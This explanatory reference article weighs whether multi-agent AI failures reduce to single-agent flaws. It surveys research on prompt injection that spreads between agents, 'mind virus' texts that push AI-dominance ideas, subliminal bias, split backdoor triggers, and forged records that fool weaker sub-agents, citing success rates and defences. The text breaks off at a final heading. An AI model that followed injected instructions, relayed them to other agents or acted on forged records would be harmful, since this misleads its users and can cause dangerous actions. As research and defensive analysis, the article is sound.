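# Do multi-agent AI safety failures reduce to known single-agent vulnerabilities?

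## What is in dispute, and what "reduce" can mean

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, running in a loop: it plans a step, uses a tool such as a web search or a payment system, observes the result and plans again. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or act on the same environment. Companies have begun to build such systems partly because their departments already depend on one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that processes new employees and has to deal with the agents that grant computer access and set up the payroll. A group of agents can cause harm that none of its members causes when tested alone, and researchers disagree about how to explain this. Some hold that the failures of groups are weaknesses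 already known from single agents. Others hold that some of these failures arise only when agents interact, and would remain even if every known single-agent flaw were fixed.

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain uses three agents to answer customers' questions. A front-desk agent takes the question, a lookup agent finds the drug in a reference work, and an editing agent cuts the entry to forty words. A customer with kidney disease asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. The front-desk agent passes on the drug's name but not the illness, because the company has instructed it to share only the personal details a task needs. The lookup agent returns the full entry, including a warning to halve the dose in kidney disease. To meet the word limit, the editing agent keeps the dose for most adults and drops the warning. The customer is told a maximum dose twice as high as it should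 be. Yet each agent had passed the company's tests before launch. The front-desk agent leaked no personal data, the lookup agent quoted its source accurately, and the editing agent added no false statements.

The front-desk agent is an orchestrator, meaning it hands out parts of a task to the other two agents, which are called sub-agents. The story has no attacker, but much of the dispute concerns attacks, and the same three weaknesses come up repeatedly.

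In prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026). Preamble first called it "command injection", after an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Task decomposition is splitting a task into parts, which every orchestrator does. It becomes misuse when somebody splits a harmful task so that each part looks harmless.

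### The reduction view

In its strongest form, the view that multi-agent failures reduce to these weaknesses runs roughly as follows.

1. Whatever an agent receives, whether from a web page, a file or another agent, arrives as content in the same input.
2. A message from another agent is therefore one more piece of untrusted input, and an agent that obeys a malicious one has fallen to prompt injection.
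3. If the message asks openly for something harmful and the agent complies, that is a jailbreak. If the message asks only for a harmless-looking fragment, somebody has decomposed the task, as one person can do with one model over several conversations.
4. So every harmful step in a multi-agent failure goes back to a flaw that some agent would also show alone.
5. Repair those flaws and the failures will end.

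The argument is attractive because it is simple and would let defenders keep the tools they have. It would also mean that a tester can replace all the other agents with a script, and that work on single agents secures groups as well. But none of the works discussed here defends all five steps. Some defend part of the argument, usually alongside something that points the other way.

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues). It divides the failures of agents into "existing" and "novel" ones. The existing failures include prompt injection, the poisoning of an agent's memory and the circumvention of human approval. The paper describes prompt injection as potentially the most significant failure, because it is common and leads to many others. The novel failures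 include the impersonation of one agent by another and the "multi-agent jailbreak", which develops across exchanges between several agents and so evades filters that look for known patterns.

Bryan and colleagues call a failure "novel" if it is unknown in generative AI systems that are not agents. Their comparison is therefore with chatbots, not single agents, so their division between existing and novel failures doesn't settle which ones reduce to single-agent vulnerabilities. One of their novel failures involves an agent that manages a database, runs short of storage and deletes old entries to make room for new ones, which a single agent can do unaided. A defender of reduction can also grant that chatbots never suffered from multi-agent jailbreaks and still insist that these are jailbreaks.

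The Red Team's later work is closer to the argument. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (Microsoft, 2026) added seven categories after a year of attacks on deployed systems. One of them, inter-agent trust escalation, covers a compromised agent that claims a false identity or inflated permissions to an orchestrator that does not check them. Microsoft likens this to the "confused deputy" of conventional software, a program with high privileges that someone with lower ones tricks into using them. The only difference is that the trick is carried out in natural language. Microsoft recommends an equally familiar remedy, which is to give every agent cryptographic credentials and reject any agent's own account of its role. Yet it also warns that evaluating models alone will not reveal this failure, and that testers must attack the complete system. That is hard to reconcile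 with the idea that a script can stand in for the other agents.

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, come nearest to claiming a common cause. They argue that failures as different as prompt injection, tool misuse and poisoned memory often begin when isolation fails at some boundary and content that should have remained data starts to steer the agent. The boundary between agents is one of five they list; the others separate an agent from its user, its tools, the execution of its decisions and its wider environment. This closely matches the reduction view, but they add that multi-agent systems open channels that single-agent systems lack, and that a compromise is much harder to undo once it has reached shared memory. For groups of agents, they propose partitioned memory, separate privileges and monitoring of who communicates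 with whom, all of which change the system rather than the individual agent.

### The opposing view

Opponents of the reduction reject the fourth step, that there must be a flawed agent somewhere in the chain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks of groups are distinct from those of single agents, and that efforts against the latter "will not necessarily" address them. Agents that each serve their own employer faithfully may still come into conflict if the employers' interests diverge. Errors that are tolerable in isolation may compound in a network. Agents may also combine or collude, giving the group capabilities or goals that can't be ascribed to any one member. The paper's strongest claim is that capable agents can produce arbitrarily bad outcomes even when each is aligned with the person it serves and the agents' objectives are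 arbitrarily similar. Inspecting those agents one by one would reveal no flaw to fix. Still, "not necessarily" allows that a great many multi-agent failures do reduce to single-agent vulnerabilities.

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues put the point more strongly in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025, since revised). They call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system whose behaviour nobody can predict by analysing the agents in isolation. They trace this to private information, networks that magnify small disturbances, goals and abilities that belong only to the group, and shared state, which helps agents coordinate and gives attackers a target. They add that monitoring is difficult because agents can coordinate through messages that look innocent even to an observer who reads every one. But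 they concede a good deal to the reduction view, accepting that many single-agent vulnerabilities persist in groups and compound there because each agent is another point of entry. They also say that the structure of these systems permits the threats they describe, but that these threats are not yet common in practice.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) makes the most sweeping claim, that even perfect alignment of every model cannot prevent failure where feedback, the pattern of connections and collective incentives dominate behaviour. It defines an emergent systemic risk as a collective property that (a) cannot be observed in evaluations of single models, (b) arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and (c) makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. Clause (a) makes these risks irreducible by definition, at least in the sense that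 single-model tests cannot predict them. The open question is which risks, if any, meet the definition. The paper leaves experiments to future work, and some of the risks it lists are doubtful candidates. Sycophancy, for instance, the tendency of a model to mirror a person's opinions at the expense of accuracy, can be observed in a conversation with one model.

Reid and colleagues make the case in the least dramatic setting. They consider a single organisation that controls all of its agents, and they set aside rival owners and, for the most part, deception. Even so, they argue, "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". They describe six ways in which such a system fails:

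- an agent's unreliable outputs spread through the network;
- messages lose or distort information;
- agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs;
- agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them;
- agents act on wrong assumptions about what the others have been told or are trying to do;
- agents that pursue sensible local goals produce a poor result overall.

The pharmacy's lost warning is an example of information lost in messages. Reid and colleagues separate entirely new kinds of failure from old ones that interaction makes worse. Both sides of the dispute often blur this distinction.

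### What it means for safety to compose

The last step of the reduction argument, from repaired agents to a safe system, rests on an assumption that one can state exactly. Let *P* be a property that both agents and systems can have. It might be "never reveals a customer's data", or it might be corrigibility, the willingness to wait for human approval and to be corrected or switched off. Let *S* be any system built from the agents *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ. Then *P* composes if, for every such system,

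*P*(*A*₁), *P*(*A*₂), …, *P*(*A*ₙ) together imply *P*(*S*).

This claim covers all systems, so a single system that lacks *P* even though all its agents have it would refute the claim. The pharmacy looks like such a system, but one could question whether an editing agent that drops warnings was ever safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a counterexample to which this objection does not apply.

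Spera represents an agent by the set of capabilities it holds. Rules determine what further capabilities follow: a rule written {*a*, *b*} → *c* means that whoever has both *a* and *b* can obtain *c*. The closure of a set, cl(*A*), is everything one can reach from *A* by applying the rules until nothing new appears. An agent is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Now let one agent hold only *u*₁ and another only *u*₂, let *f* be forbidden, and let the only rule be {*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*. Then

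cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

The two agents are unsafe only in combination. If *u*₁ is a list that matches customers to order numbers, and *u*₂ is a list that matches order numbers to medicines, then *f* is the knowledge of which medicines each customer takes.

As Spera says, the mathematics is not new. Logicians have the same result for simple systems of if-then rules, and security engineers have long dealt with privileges that become dangerous in combination. The conditions for the counterexample are also common. Of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several prerequisites at once. This figure doesn't measure how often such dependencies lead to harm.

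The counterexample refutes the claim that this particular property composes, but it leaves open whether other properties do. Spera goes too far in adding that better design of the components cannot patch the failure. If every agent must be safe alone and must also not hold *u*₁, no group of agents can assemble the pair, so every group is safe too. The same approach works in general within Spera's model. A designer can list the smallest combinations of capabilities that lead to something forbidden, pick one capability from each, and bar every agent from holding any of those picked. No group can then hold a complete combination, so no group is dangerous. This stricter property composes, and an inspector can check it one agent at a time.

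To know that *u*₁ was the capability to bar, somebody had to know the rule that joins it to *u*₂, and that rule is a fact about the system rather than about either agent. Spera proves that even deciding whether a given set is one of these smallest dangerous combinations is coNP-complete, so no known fast method works in all cases. Barring *u*₁ may also stop some agent from doing its job. Agents that never do anything compose perfectly, but they are useless. The question for any failure is therefore whether a stronger property of single agents composes, could have been found in advance, and leaves the agents useful. Software engineers often find such a property through assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component guarantees certain behaviour provided that its inputs meet stated conditions, and the designer checks that the guarantees of neighbouring components meet those conditions.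 The pharmacy never wrote down that its editing agent was safe only for readers without special conditions, so nobody checked.

### Three tests

The dispute is over whether flaws that can be found in the individual agents account for the harm in multi-agent failures. Nobody disputes that every such failure reduces in the sense that the agents, their connections, the environment and any random choices together determine what the system does, but this sense is too trivial to be useful. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) states that the behaviour of multi-agent systems emerges from interactions and not from any individual component. That is compatible with the trivial sense, because the interactions are a product of the agents and their connections.

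Even then, the opposing authors make different claims. Reid and colleagues speak of failures that cannot exist with one agent, which is a claim about causes. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that nobody can predict the behaviour from the agents in isolation. Hammond and colleagues and Bisconti and colleagues mainly ask whether single-agent repairs would help. One of these claims can be true while another is false, so this reference uses three tests to keep them separate. None of the authors named here proposes these tests as a set.

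The cause test is whether the failure also occurs in a single-agent control, where the same model works alone with the same task, information and budget. If it does, interaction was not needed. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn against skipping this comparison in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, because a failure seen in a group may not depend on the group. They found 21 evaluations of attacks for which a single-agent version makes sense, and only six of these ran one. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group, but not whether it would have worked just as well on one agent.

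The answer can fall between yes and no. Yang and colleagues distinguish effects that a group inherits from its members, effects that interaction amplifies, and effects that appear only in combination. The single-agent control should therefore compare rates and severity where possible. They also recognise properties that exist only between agents. One agent cannot collude with itself, so for collusion the control can test only whether a lone agent causes the same harm, such as an inflated price, by another route.

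Under the prediction test, a failure reduces to single-agent vulnerabilities if someone could have forecast it by testing the agents one at a time, including with scripted messages from other agents. Scripted messages are allowed because, on the reduction view, a message is just another input, which a tester can supply. But only scripts that a tester had reason to write beforehand should count. Otherwise every failure would count as predictable, because a tester with the transcript could always replay to each agent exactly what it received and watch it respond as it did.

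The test should not demand certainty either, because certainty is not available even for single agents. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever stops, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe requires predicting whether the harmless program stops, and no general method can do that. If memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but answering it remains intractable. Franco and Gershenson also argue that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. But since even a single agent can be unpredictable, a surprise in a group is not by itself evidence of anything peculiar to groups. Better evidence would be that single-agent tests predict the group's behaviour markedly worse than they predict the behaviour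 of single agents.

A failure passes the remedy test if changing the agents one at a time, without changing the connections between them, would remove it. An agent includes its model, its instructions and the filters on its own inputs and outputs. The connections include the rules for who may send what to whom, any memory the agents share and any monitor that watches several of them at once. The repair may change every agent, as long as an engineer could make and check each change without the other agents present. The system must still be able to do its work after the repair, because otherwise making an agent refuse everything would count as a remedy.

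The tests give different results for the pharmacy case. Suppose one agent receives the customer's whole question, the whole reference entry and the forty-word limit, and keeps the kidney warning, as a competent model should with both facts in view. The failure then does not occur in the single-agent control, so by the cause test it results from the division of labour. By the prediction test, it reduces to known single-agent vulnerabilities. Dropping caveats is a well-known fault of summaries, so a tester had good reason to send the editing agent a long entry full of warnings, and would have seen it drop some. A similar test would have shown the front-desk agent withholding the illness. The failure also reduces by the remedy test, since telling the editing agent never to cut a warning, whatever the length, is enough to prevent it.

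A small change to the story reverses that last answer. Suppose the company's privacy filter strips all health details from messages between the front-desk agent and the other agents, and answers go out as text messages with room for only one of the drug's ten warnings. The same single-agent tests still predict the failure. But the editing agent, however well trained, cannot tell which warning this customer needs, and the front-desk agent cannot send it the missing fact. The front-desk agent could decline to answer anyone who mentions an illness, but that would remove much of the service along with the danger. To give this customer the right dose, the company has to change what passes between the agents.

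## Injected instructions that spread between agents

A prompt injection can spread between agents if the hidden text includes an instruction to pass it on. Suppose one of a company's agents reads emails from suppliers, and an attacker sends it an email containing such an injection. If the injection works, the agent carries out the harmful task and includes a version of the text in its next messages to other agents. An accounting agent that makes payments but never reads outside email could then receive the instructions from the email agent. If it complies, it also passes them on, and the attacker may end up steering payments through an agent they couldn't reach directly.

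The reduction view has its strongest support here, because each step in the spread looks like an ordinary prompt injection. Researchers have known about this kind of spread since 2024. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes two early demonstrations. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues planted a manipulated image in the memory of one simulated agent, and it spread as agents interacted in pairs. Lee and Tiwari did the same with text in *Prompt Infection*.

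### An attack on a simulated laboratory

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such an instruction spreads and the drawbacks of stopping it. Seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory. One managed the project, another programmed the laboratory's robot, and the rest had other specialities. Once the agents had started work, the researchers sent a malicious prompt designed to cause an explosion to one agent other than the manager or the robot programmer, so the instruction usually had to reach other agents before it could do damage. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of five OpenAI models and five conditions, one of which had no defence.

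Without a defence, 23.3% of the simulations ended in an explosion. The agents mostly reworded the instruction as they passed it on, so a filter for the original wording would have missed much of the spread.

All four defences changed the agents individually. Two added a safety instruction to each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before any task. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of having dealt safely with an unrelated malicious request. Each type had a passive version, which encouraged the agent to refuse malicious instructions, and an active version, which also encouraged it to act against their spread. In a second experiment, the researchers gave agents unusual but harmless requests to test whether the defences made them less cooperative.

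| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions raised robustness by about 11 points but made agents much less willing to accept harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of these requests without a defence and 16.7% with the active instruction. The vaccines caused no such drop on average, which suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. But results varied considerably between models, and GPT-3.5 caused more explosions with safety instructions than without. All the models date from 2024, and willingness to accept odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together.

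### When spread grows and when it dies out

Whether an instruction takes over a large network depends on two numbers. Let *k* be the number of other agents that each affected agent contacts, and let *p* be the probability that a contacted agent adopts the instruction and becomes a sender in turn. One affected agent then produces *kp* new cases on average, those produce (*kp*)², and the *n*th generation has (*kp*)ⁿ. If *kp* is below 1, the generations shrink, and the average total, including the first agent, is

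1 + *kp* + (*kp*)² + … = 1/(1 − *kp*).

If *kp* is above 1, each generation is larger than the last until there are no new agents left to reach. Equivalently, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) write in *Mind Viruses* that an instruction tends to spread exponentially if agents meet more than 1/*p* others.

Suppose tests show that an agent adopts a malicious instruction one time in five, so *p* = 0.2. If each agent in a network contacts four others (*k* = 4), *kp* is 0.8, and an outbreak reaches five agents on average before it dies out. If each contacts eight, *kp* is 1.6, and the tenth generation would have about 110 agents on average, although roughly 30% of outbreaks would still die out early by chance. The agent and its test score are the same in both networks, so we can't tell from the score alone whether a network is safe.

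The calculation assumes that contacts are independent and always reach unaffected agents. In practice, agents that work together contact each other repeatedly, which changes the threshold. Agents can also recover. Wu and colleagues, who mainly study unsafe behaviour that begins without an attacker, adapt a standard epidemic model in which *k* is the rate at which an affected agent contacts others, divided by the rate at which affected agents recover. If an agent contacts eight others an hour and stays affected for an hour, *k* is 8. If it corrects itself, or an operator resets it, after half an hour on average, *k* falls to 4 and the outbreak dies out, even though *p* has not changed.

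### How readily newer models pass instructions on

Papadopoulos and colleagues used more recent models to study what they call mind viruses, ideas or goals that lead an agent to pass them on once it adopts them. They had a language model write candidate texts, kept those that spread best, and had the model vary them over several rounds.

In one experiment, a compromised agent tried to convert five other agents to an idea while working with them on a software project. Texts advocating AI dominance over humans spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. Adoption was low when the compromised agent could reach only one other agent, which had to relay the idea to the rest.

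In another experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an instruction survived only if the recipient wrote it to a file. Here the texts called for actions, from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. The first agent converted 61% of the agents it met. Later agents converted 55% if they had copied the text into the file that feeds their system prompt, but 17% if they had saved it elsewhere, mainly because they failed to pass it on. By the threshold rule, growth requires two contacts per agent in the first case (2 × 0.55 = 1.1) and six in the second (6 × 0.17 = 1.02).

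A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to each agent's standing instructions, stopped the spread almost completely. It worked even against new texts that the researchers bred to defeat it, and warned agents often persuaded affected ones to delete the spreading instruction. The warning still needs a cooperation test like the one Peigné and colleagues ran, which showed that their safety instructions also made agents less cooperative.

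Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but currently limited. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, they found several attempts to spread injected instructions, but no great success. They add that in many present-day teams an attacker has little need to spread instructions between agents, because one compromised agent already gives access to the machine they all share. The threat may be growing, however. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a September OpenAI report titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*.

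### Does the spread reduce to prompt injection?

Paul and Nandy (2026) argue in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* that this kind of failure does not reduce to a single-agent vulnerability. In their example, a compliance agent reads an instruction in a tool's output to approve every request and sends a false approval to the orchestrator, which forwards it without checking. They write that this pattern "cannot occur in single-model systems", which is true by definition if the pattern includes a message between agents. But the cause test concerns the harm, and a lone agent with the same tool output and the same power to approve could be tricked into the same false approval.

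Paul and Nandy did not run that control. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 variants of each, on a group of six agents that analysed financial documents. They used three models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate among them. Instructions hidden in tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts, instructions sent from one agent to another in 31%, manipulation of the orchestrator's coordination in 28%, and instructions typed in by the user in 19%. The most successful route, tool outputs, also exists when an agent works alone. The laboratory experiment supports the same conclusion, because Peigné and colleagues kept the robot programmer out of the draw, expecting it to follow the malicious prompt directly without involving any other agent.

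By the cause test, the kind of harm therefore usually reduces to a single-agent vulnerability. The extent of the harm may not, since a lone agent has no other agents to spread the instructions to and may lack the permissions the attacker wants. In the terms of Yang and colleagues' survey, interaction amplifies a weakness that the group inherits from its members.

The result of the prediction test depends on what the tester sends the model. Wu and colleagues gave four models 20 tasks in which an agent could take a prohibited action. On ordinary versions of the tasks, the models took it in 0–5% of runs. When a user asked for it outright, they did so in 10–90% of runs, depending on the model. The models were also given a record of half-finished harmful work, with the prohibited action as the next step, and told only to continue. They took the action in 40–95% of those runs. For one DeepSeek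 model, the rate rose from 40% with the direct request to 85% with the half-finished work. *When Child Inherits* (2026) likewise cites earlier research in which models resisted a direct injection but complied when another agent made the same request.

A tester who tries only open requests will therefore underestimate *p*, perhaps badly. But Wu and colleagues found the higher figure by giving one model a scripted history, which the prediction test allows. They ran each task once per condition and observed a single handover rather than an outbreak. Forecasting an outbreak requires *k* as well as single-agent tests. No test of an agent can measure *k*, but an engineer can often work it out from the network's design without running the group.

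The content of the spreading text is harder to predict. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed some ideas through ten handovers and found that many changed along the way. A text about American dominance became one about the processors and operating system the agents ran on, and it kept spreading just as well.

By the remedy test, the spread largely reduces to a single-agent vulnerability, because the warning that stopped it changes each agent separately. A repair can prevent an epidemic without being perfect. In the network with eight contacts, *p* only has to fall below 0.125, so a filter that catches half of all attempts, lowering *p* from 0.2 to 0.1, is enough. This matters because OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. The filter still leaves the first victim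 exposed, and a single victim with enough permissions can do serious damage. The target for *p* also depends on the network, so if the company later doubles the number of contacts, the same filter will no longer be enough.

The repair works best before an outbreak. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once many agents are affected, operators may have to reset most of them at once, because any that are still affected can convert the others again.

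Paul and Nandy's defences seem at first to be evidence against a single-agent remedy. They combined signed messages that record their origin, filters on each agent's inputs and outputs, tool permissions limited to each agent's role, and a monitor for unusual communication patterns. Together these cut the success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%, though the rates they report for the four categories of attack imply an average nearer 3.2%. The filters alone cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%, but left the rate for attacks between agents at 31%. Signing, which changes the connections between agents, reduced that rate to 2.8%.

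It is hard to see why signing would help so much against a contagious instruction. Signatures expose messages forged by outsiders, but an agent compromised by an injection is still the genuine sender, so its signature is valid. Wu and colleagues make this objection to authentication in general, since a recognised sender may itself be compromised. The result is good evidence that signing defends against forgery, but weaker evidence that contagion needs a system-level remedy.

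### A bias that spreads without an instruction

A filter can look for an injected instruction, but in *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) spread a bias through messages that never mention its subject. They use subliminal prompting, in which apparently unrelated text shifts a model's preferences. For example, prompting one small Qwen model to like the number 613 makes it answer "lion" more often when asked for its favourite animal.

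The researchers told the first of six agents to favour such a number and share its enthusiasm. Each agent then talked to the next in a chain, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that named the animal. After conversations about the most effective number, the first agent chose the lion about 66 times as often as after conversations about random numbers. The sixth agent chose it about six times as often. The effect was still statistically detectable in the last agent for only three of the ten animals.

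The effect on safety was small. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that made the model more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful. On questions about common misconceptions, accuracy differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. By contrast, an openly malicious system prompt lowered the same model's accuracy from 78.7% to 63.4%.

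The bias reduces to a single-agent vulnerability by the cause test, since it is strongest in the agent that receives the number directly. It also does fairly well on the prediction test. Weckbecker and colleagues chose their numbers by trying all 1,000 three-digit combinations on a single agent, assuming that those with the strongest effect there would also spread best. A defender could run the same search, but would have to know which bias to look for. The remedy is less clear. The link between number and animal is specific to the model, so replacing or retraining the model might remove it, but Weckbecker and colleagues say that subliminal prompting is still not well understood. A filter that checks the meaning of messages would detect only an unusual preference for a number.

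### Attacks whose parts are harmless until they meet

In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) hide an attack by splitting it in two. For example, a travel assistant's orchestrator might divide each request among a flight agent, a hotel agent and an agent, run by an outside supplier, that looks up the customer's account. An attacker adds text to the account agent's hidden instructions and puts a harmless-looking phrase, the key, in a user's request. The key and the added text trigger the harmful behaviour only when the orchestrator sends the part of the request containing the key to the account agent.

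The probability that the attack succeeds is roughly the probability that the key reaches the compromised agent, multiplied by the probability that the combination then works. If these are 0.5 and 0.8, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the attacker places the key where it has a 0.9 probability of reaching the agent, the attack succeeds 72% of the time, without any change to the models.

Arif and colleagues tested injected instructions that spread between agents on three small open models and three layouts: one in which the orchestrator contacts every agent directly, a chain, and a branching network. Averaged over the layouts, the attack succeeded in 23–33% of runs before they tuned it and 60–65% afterwards. After tuning, each model had a layout in which the attack always worked. Filters for malicious prompts and outputs caught some of the untuned attacks but did much worse against the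 tuned ones.

The experiment favours the attacker somewhat more than its description suggests. The tuning also adjusted how strongly the router favoured the compromised agent, although the attacker is supposed to have no control over routing. The "harm" was a marker word appearing in the output. In some tuned versions, the hidden text triggered the behaviour without the key in 20–50% of runs, so it was not always harmless on its own.

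A filter on a single agent could in principle detect such an attack, but it would have to be on the account agent, which the travel company does not run and the attacker has already altered. Filtering the orchestrator's input would miss the hidden text, and inspecting the account agent's instructions before launch would miss the key. Both are present in the complete input that the account agent's model receives. A filter there could check them together, though it would have to detect that two individually harmless passages are dangerous in combination. A filter on the account agent's output or tool use could also catch the harmful behaviour, if it is recognisable.

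The cause test favours reduction here. A single agent whose instructions contained the hidden text would combine the parts every time it received the key, because no routing between agents could prevent it. Such an agent has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Spreading the parts over a network makes the attack less reliable but helps conceal it, because different organisations may hold the two parts.

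The prediction test gives the opposite result. A tester could send the account agent any message, but has no reason to choose the one harmless phrase that acts as the key. A backdoor in a single agent poses the same difficulty, so the difficulty is not specific to multi-agent systems.

The result of the remedy test depends on who owns the agents. A company that runs all of them can compare each agent's instructions with an approved copy and restore any that differ, without looking at the rest of the system. The travel company cannot do this to its supplier's agent, but it can change the connections by restricting which requests reach that agent and which customer records the agent can open.

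## A strong agent relying on a weaker one

Unlike an injected instruction, which works only if an agent obeys it, a forged record can mislead an agent without containing any command. An attacker can plant one wherever an agent looks for facts. Suppose somebody adds a notice to the pharmacy's reference files claiming that the manufacturer has doubled a drug's maximum dose. The notice has an earlier date than the entry it claims to correct, so a careful reader would see that something is wrong. But to save money, a company may have an expensive model run the task and a cheaper one do the reading. If the cheaper model overlooks the date, the expensive one may never see it.

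*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tests strong agents that rely on weaker ones in two widely used coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It concludes that a system's safety depends on its weakest agent, no matter how strong the agent in charge is.

### The forged record

Each task asked about a fact from a fictional story, such as which of two people designed a treaty. The answer was in a store of files, and the researchers added a forgery that supported the wrong answer. They left the genuine record in place, so an agent could always find the right answer. Most forgeries had two warning signs: they predated the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

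One type of forgery, an "annotation", was a note in which a senior archivist claimed that others had misread the record. A "correction" was a notice that somebody had amended the record. A "stacked" forgery combined both with later sources that repeated the false claim, for a total of five forged documents in a store of 35. The researchers also tried an explicit instruction to the reader, which the models resisted everywhere.

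The measure was harmful revision, which occurs when an agent answers a question correctly without interference but gives the attacker's answer after receiving the forged record. This excludes questions the agent would have got wrong anyway.

In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker reader was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6-sol and the weaker reader was GPT-5.6-terra. The table gives the number of harmful revisions on 180 facts. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not run.

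| Tool and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weak reader alone | Orchestrator with weak reader | Orchestrator with equal reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, stacked | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
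| Claude Code, correction without warning signs | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex, correction without warning signs | 180 | – | 180 | – |

When the store contained no forgery, delegating to the weak reader caused no harmful revisions in either tool. The researchers also ran the agents in a simple program of their own, where five pairings with a weaker reader produced between 92 and 148 harmful revisions out of 180, and three pairings of a model with itself produced between 1 and 6.

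The lower rows qualify the paper's headline finding that strong orchestrators almost never fail when they read for themselves. That finding rests on 1,080 trials with two harmful revisions, and it excludes the forgeries that fooled the orchestrator when it worked alone. Codex accepted the ordinary correction on 172 facts before any sub-agent was involved. Without the warning signs, both orchestrators accepted it nearly every time, which is understandable because a genuine correction would look much the same. Delegation causes harm with forgeries that the orchestrator would usually catch and the weak reader often misses.

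It is also unclear how often real systems are set up this way. Wang and Mannby describe the cheaper sub-agent as the default in both tools, but Anthropic explains in its documentation how users can switch Claude Code's file-searching sub-agent to a cheaper model, which suggests that using one is at least sometimes the user's choice. The researchers also removed the orchestrator's own file tools to force Claude Code to delegate. In ordinary use, the orchestrator could open a suspicious record itself.

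### Is the break peculiar to multi-agent systems?

The failure seems to come from a weakness that Haiku already had. Haiku working alone was misled by the annotation on 22 facts, two more than the whole system, and replacing Haiku with a second copy of Opus removed the failure. The paper's subtitle, "A Break That Appears Only When the System Is Multi-Agent", is therefore true only if the system is compared with its orchestrator. Delegation brought Haiku's weakness into the system, and an owner who tested only the expensive model would have missed it. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar bottleneck in ordinary problem-solving, where the weaker agent's ability limited what a mixed team could do.

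A little arithmetic shows how far the weakest-link account goes. Let *r* be the probability that the reader's report supports the false answer, and let *a* be the probability that the orchestrator accepts such a report. If the orchestrator errs only when the report misleads it, the system fails with probability

*r* × *a*.

On a pure weakest-link account, *a* is 1 and the system fails as often as the reader. If the reader fails as often when it reports to an orchestrator as when it answers alone, *a* is 20/22 = 0.91 for the annotation in Claude Code, 44/58 = 0.76 for the annotation in Codex, and 75/136 = 0.55 for the stacked forgery. In the last case, the orchestrator seems to have rejected almost half of the false reports, and the system was much safer than its weakest agent.

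Being stronger doesn't help an orchestrator that has nothing to check a report against. In a separate simulation, Wang and Mannby had an attacker mislead a worker agent, which then wrote up its conclusion for a second agent that saw neither the attack nor the source. Five strong models tested in the second agent's role repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases, so *a* was 0.99. When they also saw the source, they made no errors in 780 trials.

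### What a weak reader does not explain

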